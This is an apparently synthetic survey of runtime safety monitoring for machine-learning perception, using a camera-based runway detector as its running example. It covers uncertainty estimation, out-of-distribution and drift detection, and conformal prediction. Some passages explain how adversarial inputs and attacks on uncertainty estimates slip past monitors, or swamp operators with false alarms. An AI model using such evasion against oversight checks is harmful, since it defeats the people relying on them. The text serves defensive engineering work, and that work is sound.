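# Combining uncertainty estimation, distribution shift detection and adversarial detection in deployed machine learning systems

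## What a supervisory layer does and the terms it uses

A supervisory layer is software around a deployed machine learning model that monitors the model, accepts or rejects each output, and triggers a fallback or human review for the outputs it rejects. Engineers develop such layers mainly for systems in which a wrong output can injure people, such as self-driving cars, surgical robots and aircraft. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists safety kernel, safety manager, safety bag and emergency layer as other names for the idea, and *TRIM* (2026), a paper on object detection for automated driving, adds introspection and integrity monitoring. Each detector inside the layer is called a monitor, and it produces a score or an alarm from the model's input, internal state or output.

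Models need such a layer because training fits a mathematical function to examples, and that function then returns an answer for any input of the right format, even one unlike any of the examples. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an image classifier that may confidently label a picture of a crab as "clapping", even though its training images contained nothing related to crabs. During development, engineers can catch such a mistake because people have labelled the test images. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, points out that the true answer is often missing once a model is in service. Operators then have to infer from indirect signs whether the model still works.

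More testing before deployment does not remove the problem, and Ferreira and colleagues give several reasons. The model learned from examples, so nobody has written down exactly what it should do. Engineers can rarely trace why it gave a particular answer. Images vary in too many ways to test them all, and neural networks can be wrong with high confidence.

### Three causes of failure

A camera-based landing system is a useful example. Aircraft can already land automatically at some airports, but according to *LARD* (2023), which introduced a public dataset of runway images, the existing equipment is expensive to install and maintain and reduces how many landings an airport can handle. A vision-based system would instead find the runway in a camera image and calculate the aircraft's position from where the runway appears. From several kilometres away, the runway may be fewer than ten pixels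 wide. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) estimates that errors of more than two pixels in locating the runway's corners may shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres.

The runway detector can fail on an ordinary image because it has not learned something it needed. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about an answer that more data could reduce, such as doubt caused by a type of runway marking that is rare in the training images. Aleatoric uncertainty is doubt that comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as a runway edge that covers half a pixel, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it.

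The detector can also fail because an image is unlike the ones it was trained on. A detector trained on clear daylight scenes may miss the runway in fog or through a defocused lens. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model receives in use and its training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a single input that does not come from the training distribution.

Finally, an input may be adversarial, meaning that a person has deliberately altered or built it to make a model fail. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual formal definition, in which the attacker adds a change δ to an input x, keeps the size of δ below a small limit ε, and succeeds if the model's answer for x + δ differs from its answer for x. Attackers can also alter the scene instead of the image file, for instance by painting lines on a road that a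 car's software detects as a lane. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) lists resistance to adversarial attacks among the open challenges for runway detectors. The physical evidence comes from the related task of detecting objects in aerial images. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022), specially designed patches cut detectors' average precision by up to 88% and also fooled detectors in physical experiments with scaled-down scenes. These results make an attack on a runway detector plausible, but they don't show that one would work on a moving aircraft.

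Real accidents do not always fit one cause. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a trailer in Florida, killing the driver. According to Karunanayake and colleagues, the vision system mistook the trailer's white side for bright sky. They call this a natural adversarial example, although nobody had tampered with anything. One could just as reasonably call it an unfamiliar scene, or a distinction the model had never learned.

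### What a monitor can read

The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, lists three places to monitor in its guidance on machine learning: the model's input, its output, and the internal representation in between. Three kinds of number inside a neural network help explain what happens at the output and in the internal representation.

A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. Features are the numbers that an intermediate layer computes, often the last one before the output; they are the network's internal summary of the image. Logits are the raw scores that the final layer computes from the features, one for each possible class. For a feature vector x the logits are l = Wᵀx + b, where training has set the weights W and the offsets b. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers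 that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

People usually read these numbers as probabilities, and the classifier's answer is the class with the largest one. An object detector, such as the one that looks for runways, does something similar for each box it draws and gives the box a confidence score.

Each step loses information that a monitor could use. Wang and colleagues show that the weights map some directions in feature space to zero, so an image can be very unusual in those directions and still get ordinary logits. Softmax then keeps only the differences between logits. Logits of 2 and 1 give probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27, and so do logits of 12 and 11, although the second pair may come from a much stronger response to the image. Because the probabilities must add up to one, softmax also assigns all of the probability to the known classes, even when none of them fits. Monitors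 that use features, logits and probabilities can therefore disagree about the same image, which is one reason to run more than one of them.

### Operating conditions, training data and model scope

To design monitors, engineers need to know where in the space of possible inputs a model goes wrong, as well as why. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides that space into three regions and applies the division to runway detection.

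The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which a system should work. The ODD for one runway detector requires a runway with distinctive markings, fully visible, in clear daylight without bad weather, and an aircraft inside a "landing cone". The cone runs from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles before the runway, with a descent path between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, a sideways angle of at most 4 degrees, and limits on roll, pitch and yaw.

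The in-distribution region contains the inputs that come from the same distribution as the training data, while a model's scope contains all inputs on which that model is right. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines the scope of a model f as the set of inputs x for which f(x) = Ω(x), where Ω gives the true answer. An input outside this set is an out-of-model-scope (OMS) input. Two models trained on the same images usually have different scopes, and nobody can determine either scope exactly, because that would require the true answer for every possible image.

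Dario and colleagues derive three jobs for monitors from these regions. An ODD monitor rejects inputs from conditions the system was never meant for, usually by checking rules against other sensors. An OOD monitor uses only the input data and rejects images that differ from the training set. An OMS monitor checks the model's own computations for signs of an error. Dario and colleagues also classify as OMS monitors many methods that other researchers call OOD detectors, because these methods use the model's features or logits. An alarm from such a method could mean either that the image is strange or that the model has misread a normal one.

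They draw the in-distribution region inside the ODD because they think engineers should collect training data that match the conditions they have specified. But only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images in the LARD dataset, or about 64%, fell inside the landing cone, and the team dropped the rest before training. Fog lies outside the ODD as they wrote it, but the dataset had no weather records for the ODD monitor to check, so in their experiment the OOD and OMS monitors had to catch foggy images.

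The distinction between the in-distribution region and the model's scope matters most for safety, and two images from Guérin and colleagues show how they differ. They tested a standard image classifier on images brightened by increasing factors. Accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and 38% at factors of two, three and four. At a factor of four, the model still recognised a badly washed-out cat, so an OOD monitor that rejected this image would discard a correct answer. The same model misclassified a frog in an unaltered test image, which an OOD monitor is designed to accept. The falling accuracy also raises a question about the definition of in-distribution, because nothing marks the factor at which a brightened image stops being in-distribution.

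The team then measured what share of model errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They simulated one by using the known labels, which no real system has, and tested it with two network designs and 27 combinations of normal and OOD data. Even when the OOD images came from entirely new classes, on which the model must be wrong, the median share caught was below 93%. For brightened, blurred or adversarial images it was smaller. The exact figures depend on how many OOD images the test data contains, and in a deployed system that meets fewer of them, the detector would miss a larger share of the model's errors. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge monitors by the model errors they catch. That seems right as a measure of success, but the kinds of threat still matter for planning tests, because a monitor may catch errors on blurred images and miss them on manipulated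 ones. Ferreira and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, also make this point.

Researchers disagree about how to categorize adversarial inputs. Dario and colleagues place them among the in-distribution errors, since the change is too small for a person to notice. Karunanayake and colleagues treat them as the form of distribution shift closest to the training data, and Naveed and colleagues count them as OOD. This matters because the category suggests which monitor should catch them. A monitor that checks the overall brightness of an image is unlikely to detect a change to a few pixel values, but it may well detect a printed patch on the ground. It seems safest to define adversarial inputs by the intent behind them and to leave open which region they fall in. Some adversarial inputs fail, and the model still gives the right answer. *GIT* (2023), which describes a combined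 detector, puts these failed attacks in the correctly classified group, so an alarm on one counts as a mistake, although a security team might want to be alerted.

Other papers also disagree on terms. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside the detector's ODD. A rare European sign with few training images lies inside the ODD but outside what the model covers, and another European sign may be missing from the model because of the training settings its developers chose. Hodge and colleagues call both European signs OOD with respect to the model, whereas Dario and colleagues would probably call the second an in-distribution error. Valentin and colleagues use "out-of-model-scope" for an image in which the network has failed to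 find enough task-relevant features, such as runway edges. The network is likely to make an error on such an image, but Guérin and colleagues count an image as out of scope only if the network actually makes an error on it.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most monitors compute a score, a number that should be higher for more suspicious inputs, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of anomalies that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that do. If a test set holds 1,000 normal images and 200 foggy ones, and the monitor flags 50 of the normal images and 180 of the foggy ones, its false-alarm rate is 5% and its detection rate is 90%, and lowering the threshold would raise both.

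Even with these rates, most alarms can be false when foggy images are rare. If one image in a thousand is foggy in service, the monitor above would catch 90 of the 100 foggy images among 100,000 but also flag 4,995 normal ones, so fewer than one alarm in fifty would be real.

Researchers compare monitors without choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal input, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC averages over thresholds that no operator would accept, many papers also report the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, which is the share of normal inputs that a monitor flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalies. Wang and colleagues, like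 many others, instead set the threshold so that the monitor keeps 95% of in-distribution inputs, and the error rate is then the share of OOD inputs that get through. The two figures can differ widely for the same monitor, so readers have to check which one a paper uses.

AUROC also depends on what counts as an anomaly. The same score can have one AUROC for separating OOD from in-distribution images and a very different one for separating the model's errors from its correct answers. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, describe a flaw in the second use. Some monitoring methods change how the model is trained, and if a method makes the model worse by adding errors that are easy to spot, its AUROC can rise while the system becomes less safe. They recommend measuring the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all thresholds,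 because it reflects both how often the model is wrong and how well the score detects those errors.

### Why the tools grew up apart

Long before neural networks became common, engineers in the field of dependability, who study how systems keep working despite faults, built safety monitors that check explicit rules. For a mobile robot that must not hit anyone, Ferreira and colleagues describe a rule that compares the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. This works because the laser directly measures a quantity the rule uses. A camera image has to be interpreted first, often by a neural network, and that network is the part that needs checking. Rules about the values of individual neurons would not help, since no safety engineer could say what those values mean for the system. Machine learning researchers therefore built monitors that learn statistical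 patterns from the training data, mostly without connecting these patterns to the hazards of a whole system.

Machine learning research split further. Jaeger and colleagues count four separate fields whose researchers all claim to detect a classifier's failures: misclassification detection, OOD detection, selective classification (in which a model may decline to answer) and uncertainty estimation. They trace the separation to history and to how each field measures success. Uncertainty researchers favour measures that only work for probabilities, which excludes most other scores. OOD researchers mostly test on images of new classes, as the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) confirms, but a runway detector may more often meet a familiar object in unfamiliar light. Research on adversarial inputs also developed largely separately.

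Because the four fields worked separately, researchers proposed more elaborate methods for years without comparing them across realistic kinds of failure. When Jaeger and colleagues put methods from all four fields through the same tests, one of the simplest, the largest softmax probability, performed best overall. More recent work, such as *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026), proposes measures that score a model on OOD inputs and on its own errors together.

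### From camera image to decision

The experiment by Dario and colleagues shows how the separate tools can be combined in one processing path. Suppose the camera takes an image two nautical miles before the runway. The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude, which satellite navigation and motion sensors could supply, against the limits of the landing cone. The OOD monitor then computes four properties of the image: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values are. It raises an alarm if any of them is extremely high or low compared with the training images. Both checks run before the detector because neither needs its output.

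If the image passes, the detector draws a box around the runway. The OMS monitor then checks whether the logits for that box fall within the ranges it recorded for correct detections during training. This design rejects the image if any monitor raises an alarm. It caught about half of the detector's errors on ordinary test images but also raised many false alarms. Other designs run the monitors in parallel and combine their scores into one number before applying a threshold.

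The layer passes an accepted box to the software that computes the aircraft's position. For a rejected box, it needs a fallback policy, a rule for what the system does without the model's output. The system might navigate by other instruments for a few seconds and wait for a better image, or it might alert the pilot, who would have little time to decide before landing.

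## Estimating how unsure the model is

The OMS monitor in the runway experiment checks the logits of a single detector. Another common method compares several slightly different models that all fit the training data about equally well. These models should differ only where the data leave the answer open, so the amount of disagreement is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

A single softmax output does not measure how unsure the model is. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) illustrate this in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* with a model that separates two classes. Its fitted function keeps rising outside the range of the training data, so softmax gives a distant point a probability of 1 of belonging to one class. Other functions would fit the same training data and give that point a much lower probability.

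Bayesian statistics offers a formula that takes all of these functions into account. For an input x and training data D, the probability of an answer y is an average over every possible setting θ of the network's weights:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The term p(θ | D), called the posterior, gives more weight to settings that explain the training data well. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of weights, so practical methods approximate it using a few samples or a simpler distribution.

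### Ensembles, dropout and Laplace

The most direct method is the deep ensemble. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend training five copies of the same network. Each copy starts from different random weights and is trained on the examples in a different order. The deployed system averages the copies' probabilities for each input. The team also tried training each copy on a different random resample of the data, but the results were worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so each copy has less to learn from.

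Ensembles can also predict numbers, such as the position of a runway corner. Each network then outputs a position and a variance. The average of the variances estimates the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and the variance of the positions estimates the epistemic part. If two networks place a corner at pixels 100 and 110, each with a variance of 4, the aleatoric part is 4. The epistemic part is 25, because each position lies five pixels from their average.

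Every copy in an ensemble learns from the same images, so the ensemble cannot show how the answer would change with a different training set. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) separates the uncertainty due to random variation in training from the uncertainty due to the choice of data. The first appears to be larger, which may explain why ensembles work as well as they do. But if no training image contains a certain runway marking, all five copies may make the same mistake when they encounter it.

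Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Developers often train networks with dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero for each example, and then turn it off when they deploy the network. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, pass the same input through the network many times, and calculate the mean and variance of the outputs. They prove that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, which gives the variance a theoretical meaning.

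The Laplace approximation starts from a finished network. Training has moved the weights to a low point of the loss, the function that measures how badly the network fits its examples. As Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Laplace Redux*, engineers then measure how sharply the loss curves upward around that point. If a small change to a weight raises the loss a lot, the data allow only a narrow range of values for it. If the loss hardly changes, many values would have fitted. The curvature is a matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian, and its inverse becomes the covariance Σ of a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights θ*:

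p(θ | D) ≈ N(θ*, Σ), with Σ = (∇²L(θ*))⁻¹

For a network with 10 million weights, the full Hessian would have 100 trillion entries. The software by Daxberger and colleagues therefore treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain by default. The variance of a logit is then φᵀΣφ, where φ is the image's feature vector and Σ covers the weights for that logit. This variance is large when φ points in a direction that few training images covered. It stays small for a foggy image if the earlier layers give that image features similar to those of the training images.

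*General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2025) compares the computational requirements of these methods. The family of methods it proposes includes Laplace as a special case, and the last row of the table applies to versions that keep only the diagonal of Σ.

| Method | Work per input | Training cost | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 1 forward pass | 1× | 1× |
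| Deep ensemble with K members | K forward passes | K× | K× |
| Monte Carlo dropout with K passes | K forward passes | 1× | 1× |
| Laplace and related methods | 1 gradient pass | 1× | 2× |

K can be large. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, used 10 ensemble members and 128 dropout passes for their image classifiers. If one pass takes 20 milliseconds, 128 passes in sequence take about 2.6 seconds. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second flies about 180 metres in that time. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run in parallel, but the aircraft then needs onboard hardware that can do this.

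Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, consider ensembles impractical for large models and real-time use, although they argue for a rival approach. Ensembles that need less computation may be a compromise. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) tests a design whose members share most of their weights. The design tied for the smallest prediction errors on two tabular datasets. On one of them, it scored slightly below a full ensemble on log-likelihood, which penalises confident mistakes.

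### Splitting the uncertainty into two parts

A system may need to know why its model is unsure. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is unsure what an object is. If the object is clearly visible but unfamiliar to the model, a person might recognise it. If something blocks the view, asking a person does not help, and the system should take a new picture.

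The usual way to split the uncertainty uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c, which sums over the classes c. With two classes, entropy is zero when one class has all of the probability and one bit when the classes are equally likely. For an ensemble of M members with average prediction p̄:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

The mean entropy of the ensemble members represents aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder of the total entropy, I, represents epistemic uncertainty. It is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member, and it grows as the members disagree more. Dropout passes or samples from a Laplace approximation can replace the ensemble members.

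Suppose two networks classify an image as "runway" or "no runway". The table gives each network's probability for each class, and its other columns are in bits.

| Case | Network A | Network B | Entropy of the average | Mean entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both undecided | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Opposite answers | 99/1 | 1/99 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Attack on an image of a runway | 1/99 | 1/99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

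The average prediction is 50/50 in both of the first two cases, so its entropy cannot distinguish two undecided networks from two confident ones that disagree, whereas the mutual information can. But de Jong and colleagues point out a limitation of the formula. The total uncertainty cannot exceed one bit here, so the epistemic part is zero when both networks are undecided, even if they are undecided because they have never been trained on such a scene.

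In the last case, an attacker has altered an image of a runway until both networks give 99% to the wrong answer. Because the networks agree, a monitor that uses mutual information raises no alarm. A monitor that uses total entropy would also miss the attack, because the entropy is 0.08 bits, the same as for a correct answer with 99% confidence. An attacker who knows both networks can search for a single change that misleads both.

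Researchers have also built attacks on the uncertainty estimate itself. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021), Galil and El-Yaniv alter inputs so that the model becomes more confident in its wrong answers and less confident in its right ones. The answers themselves stay the same, so tracking accuracy alone would not reveal the attack. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Kopetzki and colleagues attack networks that output a distribution over class probabilities in a single pass, and find that these networks' uncertainty estimates are not robust either. Such attacks could hide errors from a monitor, or cause so many false alarms that operators ignore the alarms.

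### Uncertainty estimates under shift

Uncertainty estimates often get worse when the data change, even without an attacker. Calibration is one way to measure this. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. To compute the expected calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence and average the gap between each group's confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size.

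Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on the much larger ImageNet. They then tested the classifiers on images with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration worsened with every method as the distortion grew. Ensembles performed best under strong distortion, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original, so size alone does not explain the ensembles' advantage.

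They also tested temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant chosen on held-out data. It gave good calibration on ordinary images but much worse calibration when the images were heavily distorted. On advertising data with altered categories, it made the predicted probabilities worse than no correction.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, later reported a more encouraging result. Under the strongest distortion, accuracy on ImageNet fell below 25%, but the AUROC for separating the model's errors from its correct answers hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, both fell. They suggest that the variety of ImageNet's training images may explain the difference. A runway detector trained on about 8,000 images might behave more like the CIFAR-10 models. Even if the AUROC stays steady, a threshold chosen on clear images may not work in fog. If fog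 raises every uncertainty score, that threshold will reject many more correct answers.

More recent studies support ensembles, with some exceptions. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) studies forecasts of the El Niño climate cycle and reports that ensemble disagreement grows with the shift, which monitoring for shift requires. Estimates of aleatoric uncertainty become less reliable because more of the uncertainty is epistemic. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* also includes tests on shifted data. On one dataset, a full ensemble again had the best log-likelihood, but a single model had the best calibration.

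### Separating the two kinds in practice

The entropy formula always produces an aleatoric and an epistemic estimate, but the two may not measure different things. Mucsányi and colleagues applied it to twelve methods on ImageNet and found rank correlations of at least 0.78 between the two estimates. On CIFAR-10, eleven of the twelve methods reached 0.93 or more. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet's training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues used a related formula to estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.91 for one of its models.

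These correlations may be weaker on the inputs that matter most for monitoring. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) found groups of strongly correlated uncertainty measures on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but mostly weak correlations on images from another dataset.

De Jong and colleagues object to using correlation as the test, because correct estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty should rise and fall together if the noisy images in a dataset are also the unfamiliar ones. In the February 2026 version of their paper, they instead change one kind of uncertainty at a time. They train on between 1% and 100% of the data to change the epistemic part, and scramble between 0% and 100% of the labels to change the aleatoric part. A good epistemic estimate should change with the amount of data but not with the share of scrambled labels, and a good aleatoric estimate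 should do the reverse.

For an ImageNet ensemble trained from scratch, the epistemic estimate passed, with a correlation of only 0.015 with the changes in accuracy from scrambled labels. The aleatoric estimate failed, with a correlation of 0.947 when only the amount of training data changed. Results were worse for three networks that started from the same pretrained weights and were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. They barely disagreed, and each estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the cause it should not respond to. Adapting a pretrained network is a common way to save time and data, so this failure matters in practice. The tests also measured averages over whole datasets, whereas a monitor has to judge one image at a time.

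Some researchers build a separate estimator for each kind of uncertainty. Kumar, Poggi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features*, report a correlation of only 0.048 between their two estimates, but they chose the settings partly to make it small. Their aleatoric estimate is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of a reference set. Mucsányi and colleagues found no correlation between this kind of distance and disagreement among human annotators, and recommend it as an epistemic estimate. Until researchers resolve such contradictions, it seems unwise for a system to rely only on the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" when choosing between asking a person and taking a new picture.

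A monitor that only has to reject likely errors does not need to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. On ordinary ImageNet images, Mucsányi and colleagues found that most methods detected errors about as well as a plain network, with AUROCs within 0.014 of the plain network's. The main argument for using an ensemble is therefore its performance on shifted data.

### Conformal prediction sets

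Conformal prediction uses an existing model's outputs to produce a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency. It needs a calibration set of held-out data with known answers. Suppose a traffic-sign classifier has 99 calibration images. For each image, engineers calculate a score of one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct sign. For the set to contain the correct sign 90% of the time, they take the 90th smallest score. In general, for n images and an allowed error rate α, they take the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest score.

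If that score is 0.7, the prediction set for a new image contains every sign with a probability of at least 0.3. A supervisory layer could accept the output when the set contains exactly one sign and reject it otherwise.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration images and the new image were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct sign. The argument works for any model, although a poor model will produce large sets.

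But the 90% is an average over images and over possible calibration sets. If a tenth of all images are hazy, and the sets contain the right sign for 95% of clear images and 50% of hazy ones, the guarantee still holds because the overall figure is 90.5%. Kumar and colleagues try to reduce such differences by calculating a separate threshold for each group of similar calibration images, which requires enough images in each group.

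Shift breaks the guarantee because the new images no longer come from the same source as the calibration images. In fog, the classifier may give the correct sign a lower probability, which raises that sign's score while the threshold stays at 0.7. If the correct sign scores above the threshold in half of the foggy images, only half of the sets contain it. The layer cannot detect these errors from the sets, since a set with one wrong sign looks the same as a set with one right sign. An attacker breaks exchangeability deliberately by searching for inputs with high scores. Ordinary video can also cause problems, because consecutive frames resemble each other and thousands of frames from a few drives may represent very few situations.

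The same ranking can turn a monitor's score into a p-value, which helps when combining several monitors, but it relies on the same assumption. Conformal prediction therefore needs a separate check that current inputs still resemble the calibration set.

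## Detecting inputs and data streams unlike the training data

A monitor can look for unfamiliar data in single inputs or in a stream. An OOD detector scores each image separately, whereas a drift test compares a group of recent images with a reference set and calculates how likely a difference at least that large would be if the data had not changed. The two tasks need different statistics because a change can be too small to detect in any single image but obvious in the average of a hundred.

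Suppose the brightness of a runway detector's training images follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and an ageing camera then raises the mean to 107.5. A monitor that rejects images beyond the darkest 1% and brightest 1% of the training images would reject about 3.6% of the new images instead of 2%, and few operators would notice. But the average brightness of 100 images normally varies with a standard deviation of only 1.5, so 107.5 is five standard deviations above the training mean. Conversely, one image with a truck on the runway barely changes an average, but the layer may have to reject that image at once.

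### Scoring a single input

The simplest check measures properties of the input without using the model. The OOD monitor in the runway experiment does this, with limits on brightness, saturation, edges and entropy. To set the limits, Dario and colleagues fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values in a fixed range, to each property of the training images and placed cut-offs at an extreme quantile such as 1%. A single value outside its limits triggers an alarm, so checking more properties produces more false alarms. If each check rejects 1% of ordinary images at each end and the properties vary independently, the four together reject 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%.

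Such a check can catch fog, glare and blur, and an engineer can see which property caused an alarm. It misses unfamiliar objects that leave the overall appearance of the image unchanged. It also misses unusual combinations of properties, because it tests each property separately. For example, it would miss an image that is fairly bright and has fairly few edges, even if no training image had both.

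The energy score uses the model's logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an input x with logits lᵢ, in its simplest form, as

E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(lᵢ)

Training tends to lower the energy of inputs like the training examples, so high energy suggests that an input is unfamiliar. Engineers compute the energy of held-out normal images, choose a threshold that accepts 95% of them, and reject any input with energy above that threshold.

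The energy score keeps information that softmax discards. Logits of 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 12 and 11, but the energies are −2.3 and −12.3. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier's highest softmax probability was 1.0 for a normal image and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, which belongs to none of its classes. The energies were further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11.

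Liu and colleagues then tested the classifier on six sets of OOD images. The miss rate, the share of OOD images that pass the 95% threshold, fell from 51% with the softmax probability to 33% with the energy score. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the six sets, so the improvement depends a lot on where engineers set the threshold. They also fine-tuned the classifier to give high energy to a large collection of other images from the web, which cut the miss rate to 3.3%, but a runway team would have to find a suitable collection of its own.

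The energy score cannot detect anything that the final layer has already discarded. The nearest-neighbour distance avoids this by using the features. In the version by Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, engineers pass every training image through the network once and store its feature vector, divided by its own length so that only its direction matters. For a new image with the normalised feature vector z*, the monitor finds the k-th closest stored vector z₍ₖ₎ and computes

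rₖ(z*) = ‖z* − z₍ₖ₎‖

A large distance means that few training images have similar features. Sun and colleagues used the 50th neighbour for CIFAR-10. With only the closest neighbour, one stray training image could make an odd input look familiar. The threshold again accepts 95% of normal images, which fixes the false-alarm rate on normal data but not the share of unfamiliar inputs the monitor will catch.

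With the same CIFAR-10 network, the nearest-neighbour distance had an average miss rate of 29% on five test sets, against 38% for both the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance. Results varied widely between test sets. On house numbers, the Mahalanobis distance missed 9% and the nearest-neighbour distance 28%.

Storage can also be a problem. With 512 features per image, the 6,410 training images in the runway experiment would need about 13 megabytes. ImageNet's 1.28 million images, with 2,048 features each, would need about 10 gigabytes. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, propose a more compact summary. They group similar training images into clusters and store only the lowest and highest value of each feature in each cluster. A new image's score is the number of its features that fall outside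 the ranges of the best-fitting cluster.

### How a stream can change

Whether a drift test can detect a change depends on what has changed. Let p(x) be the distribution of inputs and p(y | x) the probability that y is the correct answer for input x. Hodge and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in p(x) that leaves p(y | x) the same. For example, a camera may produce blurred images, or there may be more fog than the engineers expected, but the correct label for an image of a runway is still "runway".

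In a label shift, the class proportions p(y) change, but the inputs within each class look the same as before. For example, a traffic-sign classifier trained in cities would encounter a different mix of signs on motorways. If every sign were familiar, a detector that checks one image at a time would miss the shift.

In a concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the correct answers change, for example because a country gives an existing sign a new meaning. No test on inputs or outputs alone can detect this, so operators need some newly labelled data.

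### Comparing a window with reference data

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a general test for whether two sets of data differ. It uses a kernel, a function k that is close to 1 for similar inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. Engineers usually apply it to a network's features, since raw pixels are a poor guide to similarity. If x and x′ are random draws from the reference data, and y and y′ from a window of recent data, then

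MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

If the average similarity is 0.60 within the reference set, 0.62 within the window and 0.55 between them, MMD² is 0.12. The software checks whether that is unusually large by pooling the two sets, splitting the pool at random many times, and computing MMD² for each split. If 3 of 999 random splits give at least 0.12, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.004.

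Another option is to test the model's outputs. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared several approaches on artificially shifted image datasets, and testing the softmax probabilities performed best overall. For each class, this test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the softmax probabilities in the window and in the reference set. Ten classes require ten tests, so each needs a stricter threshold, such as a p-value of 0.005 instead of 0.05. The method misses changes that leave the distribution of outputs the same, even if the model is now confidently wrong.

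Operators can also use an OOD detector as a simple drift test by tracking how often it rejects inputs. If it normally rejects 5% of images, 12 or more rejections among 100 independent images would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. None of these tests shows whether weather, wear or an attacker caused the change. A low p-value also doesn't prove that the model has got worse, since a large enough window makes even a harmless change statistically significant.

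### Window length and delay

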